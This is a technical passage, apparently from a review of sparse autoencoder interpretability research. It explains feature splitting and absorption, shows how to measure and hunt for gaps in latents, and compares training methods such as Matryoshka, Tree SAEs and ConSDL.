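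The theory also offers an explanation of splitting. In Peng and colleagues' example, every pet is a cat or a dog, and all strengths are 1.

| Latents available | Directions learned | Is there a latent for all pets? | Active per pet | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | No | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | Yes | 2 | 0 |

The general latent disappears with two latents and can return with three. But the third latent does not reduce the error in this example, and using it means firing two latents instead of one. Separating the features helps the SAE only if their strengths vary. If each strength is random between 0 and 1, the two blended latents leave an average squared error of 1/12, which three separate latents remove. The sparsity limit must also allow two latents to fire per pet, or the general latent may not return at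 any width.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for search and comparison: Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of about 90 million texts, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 as the SAEs got wider.

The theory predicts that many latents in a narrow SAE will reappear in every wider one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of decoder directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron matched a direction in all five wider SAEs with a cosine of at least 0.7. Matching by firing patterns instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. At 32,768 latents, 48.5% of Gemini directions reappeared in both wider SAEs. That is close to the 54.5% shared by two SAEs of that width that differed only in random seed, so the seed accounts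 for much of the mismatch.

SAEs trained on different data should also share the features that are common in both sets. Across five mixtures of texts, pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the shared fraction was at most 15% and usually about 1%. Some pairs of mixtures overlapped, but others had no datasets in common, including one pair with the datasets built from Wikipedia in one mixture and the rest in the other. Latents that fired often in both mixtures were more likely to have a match in the other SAE, as the theory predicts.

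To test whether parents return, the researchers looked for latents that matched word prefixes, places and species. Average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of these hierarchies. The clearest example of a parent that disappeared and returned was the prefix "a" in the Gemini SAEs. For each width, the table shows the latent whose decoder direction was mostly "a" and the share of words on which it fired.

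| Latents | $k$ | Words in "ab" | Words in "ah" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words, and each also contained some of the "a" direction. At 131,072 latents, the general latent again fired on nearly all the words, alongside the specific latents.

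However, the widest SAE also had four times the $k$. When Peng and colleagues also trained narrower SAEs with $k = 128$, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a sparsity limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence for loosening that limit than for widening the dictionary.

The widest Gemini SAE also contained 114,762 pairs of latents, such as "food" and "potatoes", in which the general latent usually fired when the specific one did but also fired more widely. General and specific latents can evidently coexist in large numbers. This does not contradict Dorrell's result, because these SAEs had no L1 penalty and the specific latent in a pair could sometimes fire without the general one. Because of these possible exceptions, the pairs also do not show that the general latents are free of gaps.

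### Weighing the two views

Under both views, a narrow SAE will miss some concepts, and some of its latents will combine concepts. The views differ on whether a wider SAE with suitable sparsity would separate the combined concepts.

Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 between 35 and 44 at every width from 768 to 98,304. According to the atomic theory, limiting L0 in this way could have produced combinations like "Einstein" even in a very wide dictionary. To test this, one could train SAEs of the same width at several values of L0 and apply a meta-SAE to each. If the theory is correct, latents should share fewer components as L0 approaches the right value.

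Decomposing latents cannot show which set of latents the model uses, because the decomposition works in both directions. Leask and colleagues describe the latents of a wide SAE using components like those of a narrow one. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, treating the latents of their widest SAE as stand-ins for the true features. For example, they decompose a latent from a narrower SAE into parts for the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and several other concepts.

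The 70% figure is also less decisive because latents with similar directions can fire on different words. In the pet example, the direction "2 pet + cat + dog" has a cosine of 0.87 with "pet + cat" and 0.82 with "pet" alone. All three would count as matches at a threshold of 0.7, although "pet + cat" fires only on cats and the other two fire on every pet. Similarly, the direction of the "a" latent stayed mostly "a" even though the latent stopped firing on most of the words in three of the four groups. Comparing firing patterns gives better evidence, and by that measure more than a third of the latents still have no persistent match. In simulations that met the theory's assumptions and used the right $k$, more than 90% of latents persisted under a stricter threshold.

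Peng and colleagues' results also may not carry over to chat models, because an embedding summarizes a finished text, while a chat model produces a separate activation for each token and uses it to predict what comes next. They name activations inside language models as the next thing to test. Until someone does, their results are only suggestive about concepts such as deception in a chat model.

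Even if atomic features exist, more width may not always help. Dorrell shows that under an L1 penalty, ever wider dictionaries keep refining their categories until each distinct direction in the data has its own latent. Reaching this limit requires dictionaries far larger than any in use, but it means that an L1 SAE may keep splitting latents after it has found the model's features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still calls identifiability a "stubborn issue" for SAEs. It points to work that fine-tunes the language model around a fixed SAE so that the activations have a unique sparse description. But this changes the model, so it doesn't tell us which concepts the original model used.

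If someone needs a latent for a general concept but finds only specific ones, the most useful next step is probably to try an SAE of the same width with a higher L0. If a general latent appears, it should be tested on examples of every specific case. If none appears, a k-sparse probe can show how many of the specific latents are needed to cover the concept.

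## Finding the gaps that nested concepts leave in a latent

Feature absorption can leave gaps in an SAE's latent for a general concept, where a more specific latent fires instead. These gaps are easy to overlook because someone inspecting the general latent wouldn't think to read the text where they occur.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data with four features, and it recovered all of them. They then made one change to the data, allowing feature B to fire only when feature A was also on, and this produced absorption. B is on for 5% of inputs and A is still on for 25%, so A appears without B on 20%.

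The SAE again recovered the two unrelated features. The latent for A kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever B was present, so it detected A with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of only 0.8. The latent for B fired on every input with B, and its decoder direction became a blend of A and B.

A short proof explains this result. Let $\delta$ be the amount of A's direction that B's latent has absorbed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$ are

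$$e_A = w_A - \delta w_B, \quad d_A = w_A, \qquad e_B = w_B, \quad d_B = w_B + \delta w_A$$

| Input | Share of inputs | A's latent | B's latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.20 | $1$ | $0$ | $w_A$ |
| A and B | 0.05 | $1-\delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)w_A + w_B + \delta w_A = w_A + w_B$ |
| Neither | 0.75 | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, because B's latent adds exactly what A's latent leaves out. The average L1 cost, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is

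$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

The sparsity loss falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The SAE loses no accuracy, so any positive sparsity penalty favours the absorbed version.

The proof lets $d_B$ grow longer as it absorbs more of A, which most SAEs forbid. If $d_B$ has to have length 1, B's latent must fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate, and the cost becomes

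$$0.20 + 0.05\,\big(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\big)$$

At $\delta = 1$ this is about 0.27. The reduction in loss shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, but the loss still falls continuously as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so training can move gradually from the correct solution to the absorbed one. The number of active latents, by contrast, drops only when $\delta$ reaches 1 and A's latent turns off.

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption can still improve their reconstruction by freeing a latent to represent something else. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$ on 12 features. Ten fired independently, each on 15% of inputs, the parent fired on 40%, and the child fired on 60% of the parent's inputs. The SAE showed clear absorption. An average of 2.14 features are active per input, so the correct dictionary needs more than the 2 latents allowed, while full absorption reduces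 the number needed to 1.90. If $k$ were above 2.14, both dictionaries would reconstruct the data perfectly and absorption would not lower the loss. This suggests that a higher L0 should reduce absorption in TopK SAEs, and it does in those trained on language models.

### Partial absorption

The features in this example are always on at the same strength. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of A slightly, its latent no longer turned off completely.

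| Strength of A | Strength of B | A's latent | B's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. The numbers fit the formula for decoder directions of length 1, because $1.27 = \sqrt{1 + 0.78^2}$. B's latent therefore supplies about 0.78 of A's direction, and A's latent supplies the remaining 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. In the last row, B's latent supplies slightly too much, and A's latent stays off because it can't take a negative value to correct the excess. B's latent seems to have absorbed roughly the amount of A that is nearly always present.

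Anyone using A's latent as a detector would have to decide whether 0.22 counts as firing. A threshold of 0.5 would work well on inputs with A alone but miss nearly every input with both concepts.

A child feature's latent can absorb part of its parent's direction even when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another test, the child B appeared without its parent A in 5% of its cases. When both were present, A's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00, so B's latent had absorbed about a third of A's direction. When B appears alone, its latent therefore wrongly adds some of A.

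A rough calculation shows how the two effects balance. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of B's cases without A. Absorbing an amount $\delta$ saves about $\lambda\delta$ when both are present and adds a squared error of about $\delta^2$ when B is alone. The total is lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\,(1-\varepsilon)}{2\,\varepsilon}$$

or at 1 if this is larger. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the absorbed amount is 0.10 when 5% of B's cases lack A, 0.50 when 1% do, and almost 1 when 0.5% do. A few exceptions in the training data therefore limit absorption without preventing it, and a stronger penalty makes them count for less.

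### The missing "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, by asking it for the first letter of a word. Each prompt gives a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with a new word whose first letter the model has to give. They took the model's activation at that word, from which a linear probe can predict the letter.

In a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe for S classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly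 on "short" as latent 6510 usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

To see whether the model uses this S component, the researchers ablated each latent in turn, setting it to zero. They measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the S component from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, it had no significant effect. These results show that the model gets the first letter of "short" from the part of latent 1085 that points along S.

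Chanin and colleagues also tried to make the model name the wrong first letter of a word by zeroing the latent for the true letter and raising the latent for another. In layers 7 to 9, this worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because zeroing a latent that is already off does nothing, but the researchers did not test whether it was the cause. People who try to suppress a concept by turning down its latent are likely to have the same difficulty.

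### Counting absorbed tokens

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the share of correctly probed tokens that are absorbed. A token counts as absorbed if it meets three conditions:

1. The linear probe identifies its first letter correctly.
2. No main latent for that letter fires. These include the pieces of a split concept, which the researchers find with k-sparse probes.
3. The latent with the largest ablation effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

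The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, or any lead between 0.5 and 3.0, to work about as well. Most absorbing latents had a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15 with the probe, so someone searching for latents that resemble the probe would probably miss them.

The measure doesn't work in late layers. Around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the model moves information about the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it gives its answer. In later layers, ablating a latent at the word has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not the latent absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues therefore report results only up to layer 17, though they believe absorption continues in later layers.

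The measure also undercounts absorption in the layers where it works. It excludes tokens on which several latents share the missing direction and tokens on which the main latent fires weakly. It would count most of the partial absorption in the artificial example as zero.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, changed the measure to include these cases. They replaced ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. If latent $i$ has value $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, it contributes $c_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$ along the probe's direction $p$. When the main latents contribute less than the full amount of the concept in the model's activation, the score for that token is

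$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} c_i + \sum_{\text{main}} c_i}$$

In the second row of the partial absorption table, B's latent contributes 0.78 and A's latent 0.22, so the score is 0.78. But by default, the "absorbing" group includes every other active latent with a positive contribution, however small, so latents that overlap with the probe by chance also raise the score. This could be a problem when hundreds are active.

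A stricter version of the absorption test requires the main latents to be off and one other latent to supply at least 40% of the concept's direction, with a cosine of at least 0.025. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this version on GPT-2 and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. Absorption figures from different papers are comparable only if they come from the same version of the test.

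### Width, L0 and a trade-off

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1-penalized SAEs for two other small models. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0, with no obvious pattern from layer to layer. Karvonen and colleagues found the same two trends in a larger set of SAEs, although one design, discussed in the next section, got only slightly worse with width.

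The clearest numbers come from *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 36 of the *SAEBench* SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the strict measure and nearly 169,000 tokens. TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents had average absorption rates of 22–32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. At an L0 of 160 or more, no TopK SAE exceeded 2.4%. This fits the earlier evidence that an L0 of about 200 suits Gemma-2-2B and that many published SAEs have too low an L0.

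Raising L0 does not produce a clean latent, though. The table shows averages over the 26 letters for the main latent, except in the last column, which pools all tokens and so gives common letters more weight.

| TopK SAE | Precision | F1 | Chance that the main latent fires when a more specific one does | Tokens absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 latents, L0 of 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 4% |
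| 65,000 latents, L0 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 41% |
| 65,000 latents, L0 of 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 3% |
| 65,000 latents, L0 of 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0% |

At an L0 of 160, the gaps have mostly closed, but more than half of the main latent's firings are wrong. At 640, the main latent for one letter fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. A low absorption rate therefore doesn't guarantee a good detector, because a latent that fires on almost everything has no gaps. The narrow SAE has the best F1 of the four, although narrow SAEs are the most prone to hedging.

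The two studies seem to disagree about SAEs with an L1 penalty. Karvonen and colleagues rank this design worst for absorption, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues find rates of at most 7.8%, well below the worst TopK SAEs. Their different measures probably explain much of the disagreement. At low L0, these SAEs often have no latent that reliably covers the letter, and no single latent supplies the missing direction. The strict measure doesn't count such tokens as absorbed, but the *SAEBench* score can add up many small contributions.

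### What fills the gaps

The strict measure also identifies the absorbing latents. In a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main latent for S misses 682 of the test tokens that start with S. Other latents absorb 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. It fires on tokens containing "st", such as "stasis", but only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. The rest include "isStatic" and "RestController".

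This relation is looser than the one between "short" and "starts with S". Across 31 SAEs, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents, and none fired mainly on tokens that activate the main latent. They conclude that absorption happens between overlapping concepts, not between a parent concept and a child inside it. Their comparison partly guarantees this result, since absorbing latents are defined as firing where the main latent doesn't. Better evidence is that about half of the tokens that activate the absorbing latents don't start with the relevant letter. A search for gaps should therefore include concepts that overlap with the one of interest, as well as its subtypes.

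A latent's gaps can also come from many absorbing latents. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Many represented a word or word stem, often together with its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor".

In TopK SAEs, the main latent often still detects the letter but does not fire because other latents have higher values. At an L0 of 20, its value before selection was positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only a more specific latent fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. At an L0 of 80 or more, it typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th on such tokens, so allowing a few more latents to fire would not make it fire.

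Latents can miss tokens for reasons other than absorption. For each letter, Zhang, Lin and colleagues also picked the most specific latent that covered at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Across all the SAEs, absorption explained only 19% of the tokens that these latents missed. Many of the others were words whose first letter the model represents weakly. The probe correctly classified 84 Indonesian verbs starting with "ber-" that the latent missed, and only one of them was absorbed.

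### Searching without a list of concepts

All of these measures require a labelled concept. A search that needed no labels could check a whole dictionary, including concepts nobody had thought to test.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed when a more specific latent fired and no main latent did, without using a probe to check the directions. Across TopK SAEs, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the strict measure, or 0.993 when they also chose the main latents without a probe. They still needed to know which tokens started with each letter.

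Another idea is to search for pairs of latents that have similar effects on later layers but never fire together. Latents 6510 and 1085 are such a pair, since both indicate that a word starts with S. Researchers tried this on Gemma-2-2B with two SAEs at different layers, but it did not reliably identify absorption. Some pairs were unrelated, and others did fire together when given a suitable prompt. Latents for single tokens also cause false alarms. For example, the latents for "Barack" and "Obama" have similar effects but never fire together, because they respond to different tokens. The method would also fail if the SAE used to measure the effects had absorbed the same features.

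Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ. In the artificial example, full absorption reduces the cosine between these directions to 0.71 for each of the two affected latents. The signal would be much weaker in a real SAE. Latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the S direction, and adding a component that small to a decoder direction turns it by only about 7 degrees, for a cosine of 0.99 with the original. Encoder and decoder directions can also differ for other reasons. Labels are so far the only reliable way to find the gaps.

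### A formula for a different kind of absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold at which absorption becomes worthwhile, but it uses the word for nearly the reverse of the case for which Chanin and colleagues introduced it. In *HiPACE*, one latent for a shared parent replaces the latents for its children, so the SAE would keep "fruit" and lose "apple", "banana" and "pear". In Chanin and colleagues' sense, the "apple" latent survives and the "fruit" latent stops firing on apples.

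Their model has a parent direction $v$ and a child direction $v + \alpha r_i$ for each child, where all the $r_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to $v$ and to one another. The number $\alpha$ is the size of what makes each child distinctive. When $k$ children are active, the activation is $kv$ plus the $k$ distinctive parts. An SAE with a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent can represent this in two ways:

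- One latent per child leaves no error and costs $\lambda k$.
- A single latent for the parent loses the distinctive parts, for a total cost of $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$.

The parent latent is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and three children are active. The threshold for $\lambda$ is then $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 0.90 for separate latents and 1.05 for the parent latent, so the separate latents remain. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25, and the parent latent replaces them. If only one child is active, the parent latent never has the lower loss, because it adds an error without reducing the number of active latents. This limits the formula's use for language models, because a token that names a fruit usually names just one.

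On artificial data, the switch between the two ways happened within 15% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the researchers calculated the loss for the same two options without training SAEs. When they did train TopK SAEs, the switch happened within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the distinctive parts.

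The evidence from a language model is harder to interpret. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used Pythia-160M and word families from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to measure how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched a family's parent than its children. This gap should be larger when the threshold is lower. After adjusting for family size, the correlation between the gap and the estimated threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On held-out families, it was −0.61 and −0.91, and random groups of words did not reproduce these results.

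However, they had originally planned a different test, which measured how often one latent was the strongest for every word in a family. They registered in advance that it would pass with a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They attribute the failure to an effect of family size and developed the second measure afterwards, with a different version for each layer. The test on new families guards against a chance finding, but the estimated threshold and the gap both depend on the same model's activations, so some of the correlation may reflect how the model arranges the families, regardless of what the SAE does with them.

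*HiPACE* notes that the threshold does not predict the kind of gaps Chanin and colleagues measure. The threshold may help explain why an SAE has no latents for the members of a family, but users can't tell from it whether the "fruit" latent will fire on apples.

### How to hunt for false negatives

The following steps check a latent that someone intends to rely on. They assume that the concept is clear enough to label.

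1. List the specific cases and the overlapping concepts. For "starts with S", these would include common words, names, frequent letter pairs such as "st", capitalized forms and words from other languages. A language model can suggest more.

2. Collect at least ten examples of each case and calculate recall separately for each. Overall recall hides small gaps, since missing every example of a case that makes up 1% of the total lowers it by only 0.01. Ten examples are enough to reveal a large gap. If the latent misses half of a case's examples, the chance of seeing no misses in ten is about one in a thousand.

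3. Train a linear probe on the same layer and set aside the examples it gets wrong. If the probe can't find the concept there, the model may represent it weakly, and changing the SAE is unlikely to help.

4. Use the earlier k-sparse test for splitting to find any other latents that share the concept. An example counts as a miss only if all of these latents fail.

5. Record how strongly the latents fire as well as whether they fire. Partial absorption shows up as a group of examples on which the main latent is much weaker than usual. In a TopK SAE, also check the latent's value before the selection step. A positive value on a miss suggests that the latent detected the concept but lost its place.

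6. For each miss, calculate the contribution $c_i$ of every other active latent along the probe's direction. One latent that supplies 40% or more of the concept's direction is a strong candidate. If several latents supply it together, examine them as a group. If none do, the SAE has probably failed to reconstruct the concept on that example, which is a different fault.

7. In early and middle layers, ablate the candidate and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Then remove the probe's direction from the candidate and ablate it again. If the effect disappears, the candidate was supplying the missing concept.

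8. Decide what to do about each gap. Adding the absorbing latent to the detector works for "short", because every such word starts with S. It works badly for the "st" latent, since 44% of the tokens it fires on do not. When dozens of latents share the gaps, it is simpler to use the probe as the detector or to train a different SAE.

9. Test the repaired detector on new examples, including cases that were not on the original list. The first list reflects what its author expected, and absorption can leave gaps where nobody expects them.

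## Choosing a training method, and judging it by scores that can be trusted

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but usually increases absorption. Raising L0 stops a latent from missing tokens it should fire on, but makes it fire on more of the wrong ones. Researchers have therefore tried changing the training method. Each method helps with some kinds of correlation, but several have drawbacks that would not show up in their own tests.

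### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In a tied SAE, each latent's encoder and decoder share one direction. This prevents the usual mechanism of absorption, in which the parent latent's encoder subtracts part of the child's direction while its decoder direction stays the same.

Suppose parent A appears alone with probability $p$ and alongside child B with probability $q$, and their directions have length 1 and stand at right angles. Without offsets, a tied SAE with two latents can reconstruct every input exactly only if it uses the true directions or rotates both by an angle $\theta$:

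$$u = \cos\theta\, w_A - \sin\theta\, w_B, \qquad v = \sin\theta\, w_A + \cos\theta\, w_B$$

For angles up to 45 degrees, the average L1 penalty is $p(\cos\theta + \sin\theta) + 2q\cos\theta$. With the earlier values of $p = 0.20$ and $q = 0.05$, it rises from 0.30 for the true directions to 0.35 at 45 degrees. The untied SAE could lower its penalty to 0.27 through absorption. If B is present in more than about 41% of A's cases, the 45-degree rotation has a lower penalty than the true directions. Even then, small rotations raise the penalty, so training that starts near the true directions should stay there.

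Tying does not prevent hedging, since the single latent that tilted toward a child feature in the earlier calculation was already tied. Tied latents also pick up interference when features overlap. If $w_A \cdot w_B = 0.2$, A's latent picks up a fifth of B's strength whenever B appears, and its encoder cannot subtract this without changing the decoder too. The argument for tying is based on toy examples like these.

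### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a method named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

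$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \text{auxiliary terms}$$

The early latents have to cover as much as they can, so they tend to learn general concepts. Later latents can specialize.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the inner group contains only A's latent. If that latent fires at $1-\delta$ instead of 1 when B is present, the inner reconstruction gains a squared error of $\delta^2$, which B's latent cannot correct because it is outside the group. With an L1 penalty at both levels, the weaker firing reduces the total penalty by $2\lambda\delta$. If we hold the decoder direction of A's latent fixed, the best $\delta$ is therefore $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, about 1% of A's direction is absorbed, while an ordinary SAE would absorb all of it.

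Bussmann and colleagues first showed the effect on artificial features arranged in a tree, where the parents' latents kept firing alongside their children's. They then tested SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the latent for female words did not fire on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words still fired on the name.

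The main test compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka SAE's latents were nested in groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. At an L0 of 40, the absorption score was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less well (70% of the variance against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

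This advantage is largest at low L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs once L0 exceeded 200. Evidence discussed earlier suggests that the right L0 for this model is about 200, where TopK SAEs show little absorption. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from comparing designs at low L0, where ordinary SAEs do especially badly.

Nesting also does not guarantee that a latent will pass the seed test. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps early latents general but does not ensure that separate runs find the same ones.

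### Balancing absorption against hedging

The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, and narrow SAEs hedge. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues conclude that the method trades absorption for hedging. For a parent and child, absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder direction, while hedging adds some. They therefore gave each group a weight $\beta_m$, so that the two effects might cancel:

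$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \big( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \big) + \text{auxiliary terms}$$

Here $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty for the first $m$ latents. If every weight is 1, this is an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. If only the full dictionary has a nonzero weight, it is an ordinary SAE.

Their toy example has a parent that is active on 25% of inputs and three children, each active on 15% of the parent's inputs. The inner group contains one latent. The parent's latent had negative components of the children when the inner group had no weight, and positive components when the weight was very large. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled and the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly.

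For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they trained BatchTopK versions with five nested groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and an L0 of 40. They set each group's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger group's weight. With a multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32, the SAEs did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (explained below), and absorption remained low.

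One weight per group cannot suit every feature, because the balance depends on how often each child appears with its parent. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but they have not tried it.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

A Matryoshka SAE encourages general latents without specifying which latents belong under which. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific latent to a parent and lets it fire only if the parent fires. A parent therefore cannot switch off completely when its assigned child fires, although it can still fire very weakly. The method also uses the nested reconstruction loss, so it could inherit the hedging that comes with narrow inner groups, but Cao and colleagues did not measure this.

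In tests on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using SAEs with about 24,600 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80, Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Their main weakness is that many latents never fire, often because their parent rarely fires. Moving such latents during training to parents that fire more often reduces the problem. In one test of a four-level tree, 8% of the third level's latents were dead without this step and almost none with it.

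Cao and colleagues also show that firing patterns alone are a poor guide to which concepts are nested. One latent responded to times such as "weekdays" and "morning". Another responded to "Republican" and "Democrat" and fired only when the first one did, so it looked like a child of the time latent. But the time latent fired very weakly on those tokens, and the two concepts are unrelated. Cao and colleagues therefore also train a linear probe for the child's concept and require both decoder directions to align with it.

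*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses another method, Matching Pursuit. The SAE picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. It could then remove a general concept first and find a specific one in the remainder. This worked on artificial hierarchies, but Cao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, Matching Pursuit SAEs had clearly more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs.

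### Penalizing similar directions

Mixed latents share components, so one option is to penalize decoder directions for pointing the same way. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) include such a penalty in *Beyond SAEs*. For each latent active on an input, they find the most similar latent that is also active and penalize the pair if its cosine similarity exceeds a margin. They tested the penalty on Pythia-160M and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using dictionaries of 12,288 latents. It reduced near-duplicate latents from 3,191 to 0 on Pythia and from 5,564 to 1 on CLIP.

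Removing duplicate latents does not necessarily separate correlated concepts. When the "short" latent has fully absorbed the "starts with S" direction, it never fires together with the "starts with S" latent, so a penalty on latents that fire together would not affect this pair. A penalty on all pairs would affect it, but the decoder direction of the "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction. A penalty strict enough to remove so small an overlap would also push apart many directions that overlap for good reasons, as "December" and "Christmas" did in the autoencoder trained on word lists.

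### Sparse coding without a trained encoder

The main change that Choi and colleagues make is to remove the encoder. An ordinary SAE calculates its latents in a single pass, which is fast but may not give the best combination for its own dictionary. Their method, ConSDL, solves a small optimization problem for every input:

$$z(x) = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\, z - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

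The training method takes 30 steps to find which latents should be active, then 5 more without the L1 penalty to correct their strengths. It updates the dictionary only after these steps.

On artificial data with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features per input, ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. TopK SAEs did well with 3,072 features, where matched directions had an average cosine of 0.98, but failed with 12,288, where the average was 0.18. This test doesn't show how either method handles co-occurrence, because its features fire independently.

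On real activations, ConSDL did better than SAEs on the seed test. Across two language models (GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M) and two vision models, ConSDL's decoder directions from separate runs were 18% more similar than the average for six SAE designs, and its latents' values were 36% more strongly correlated. Compared with the best of the six on each measure, the gains were 2% and 13%. In one comparison on CLIP, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.78 for ConSDL, 0.56 for TopK and 0.27 for Matryoshka.

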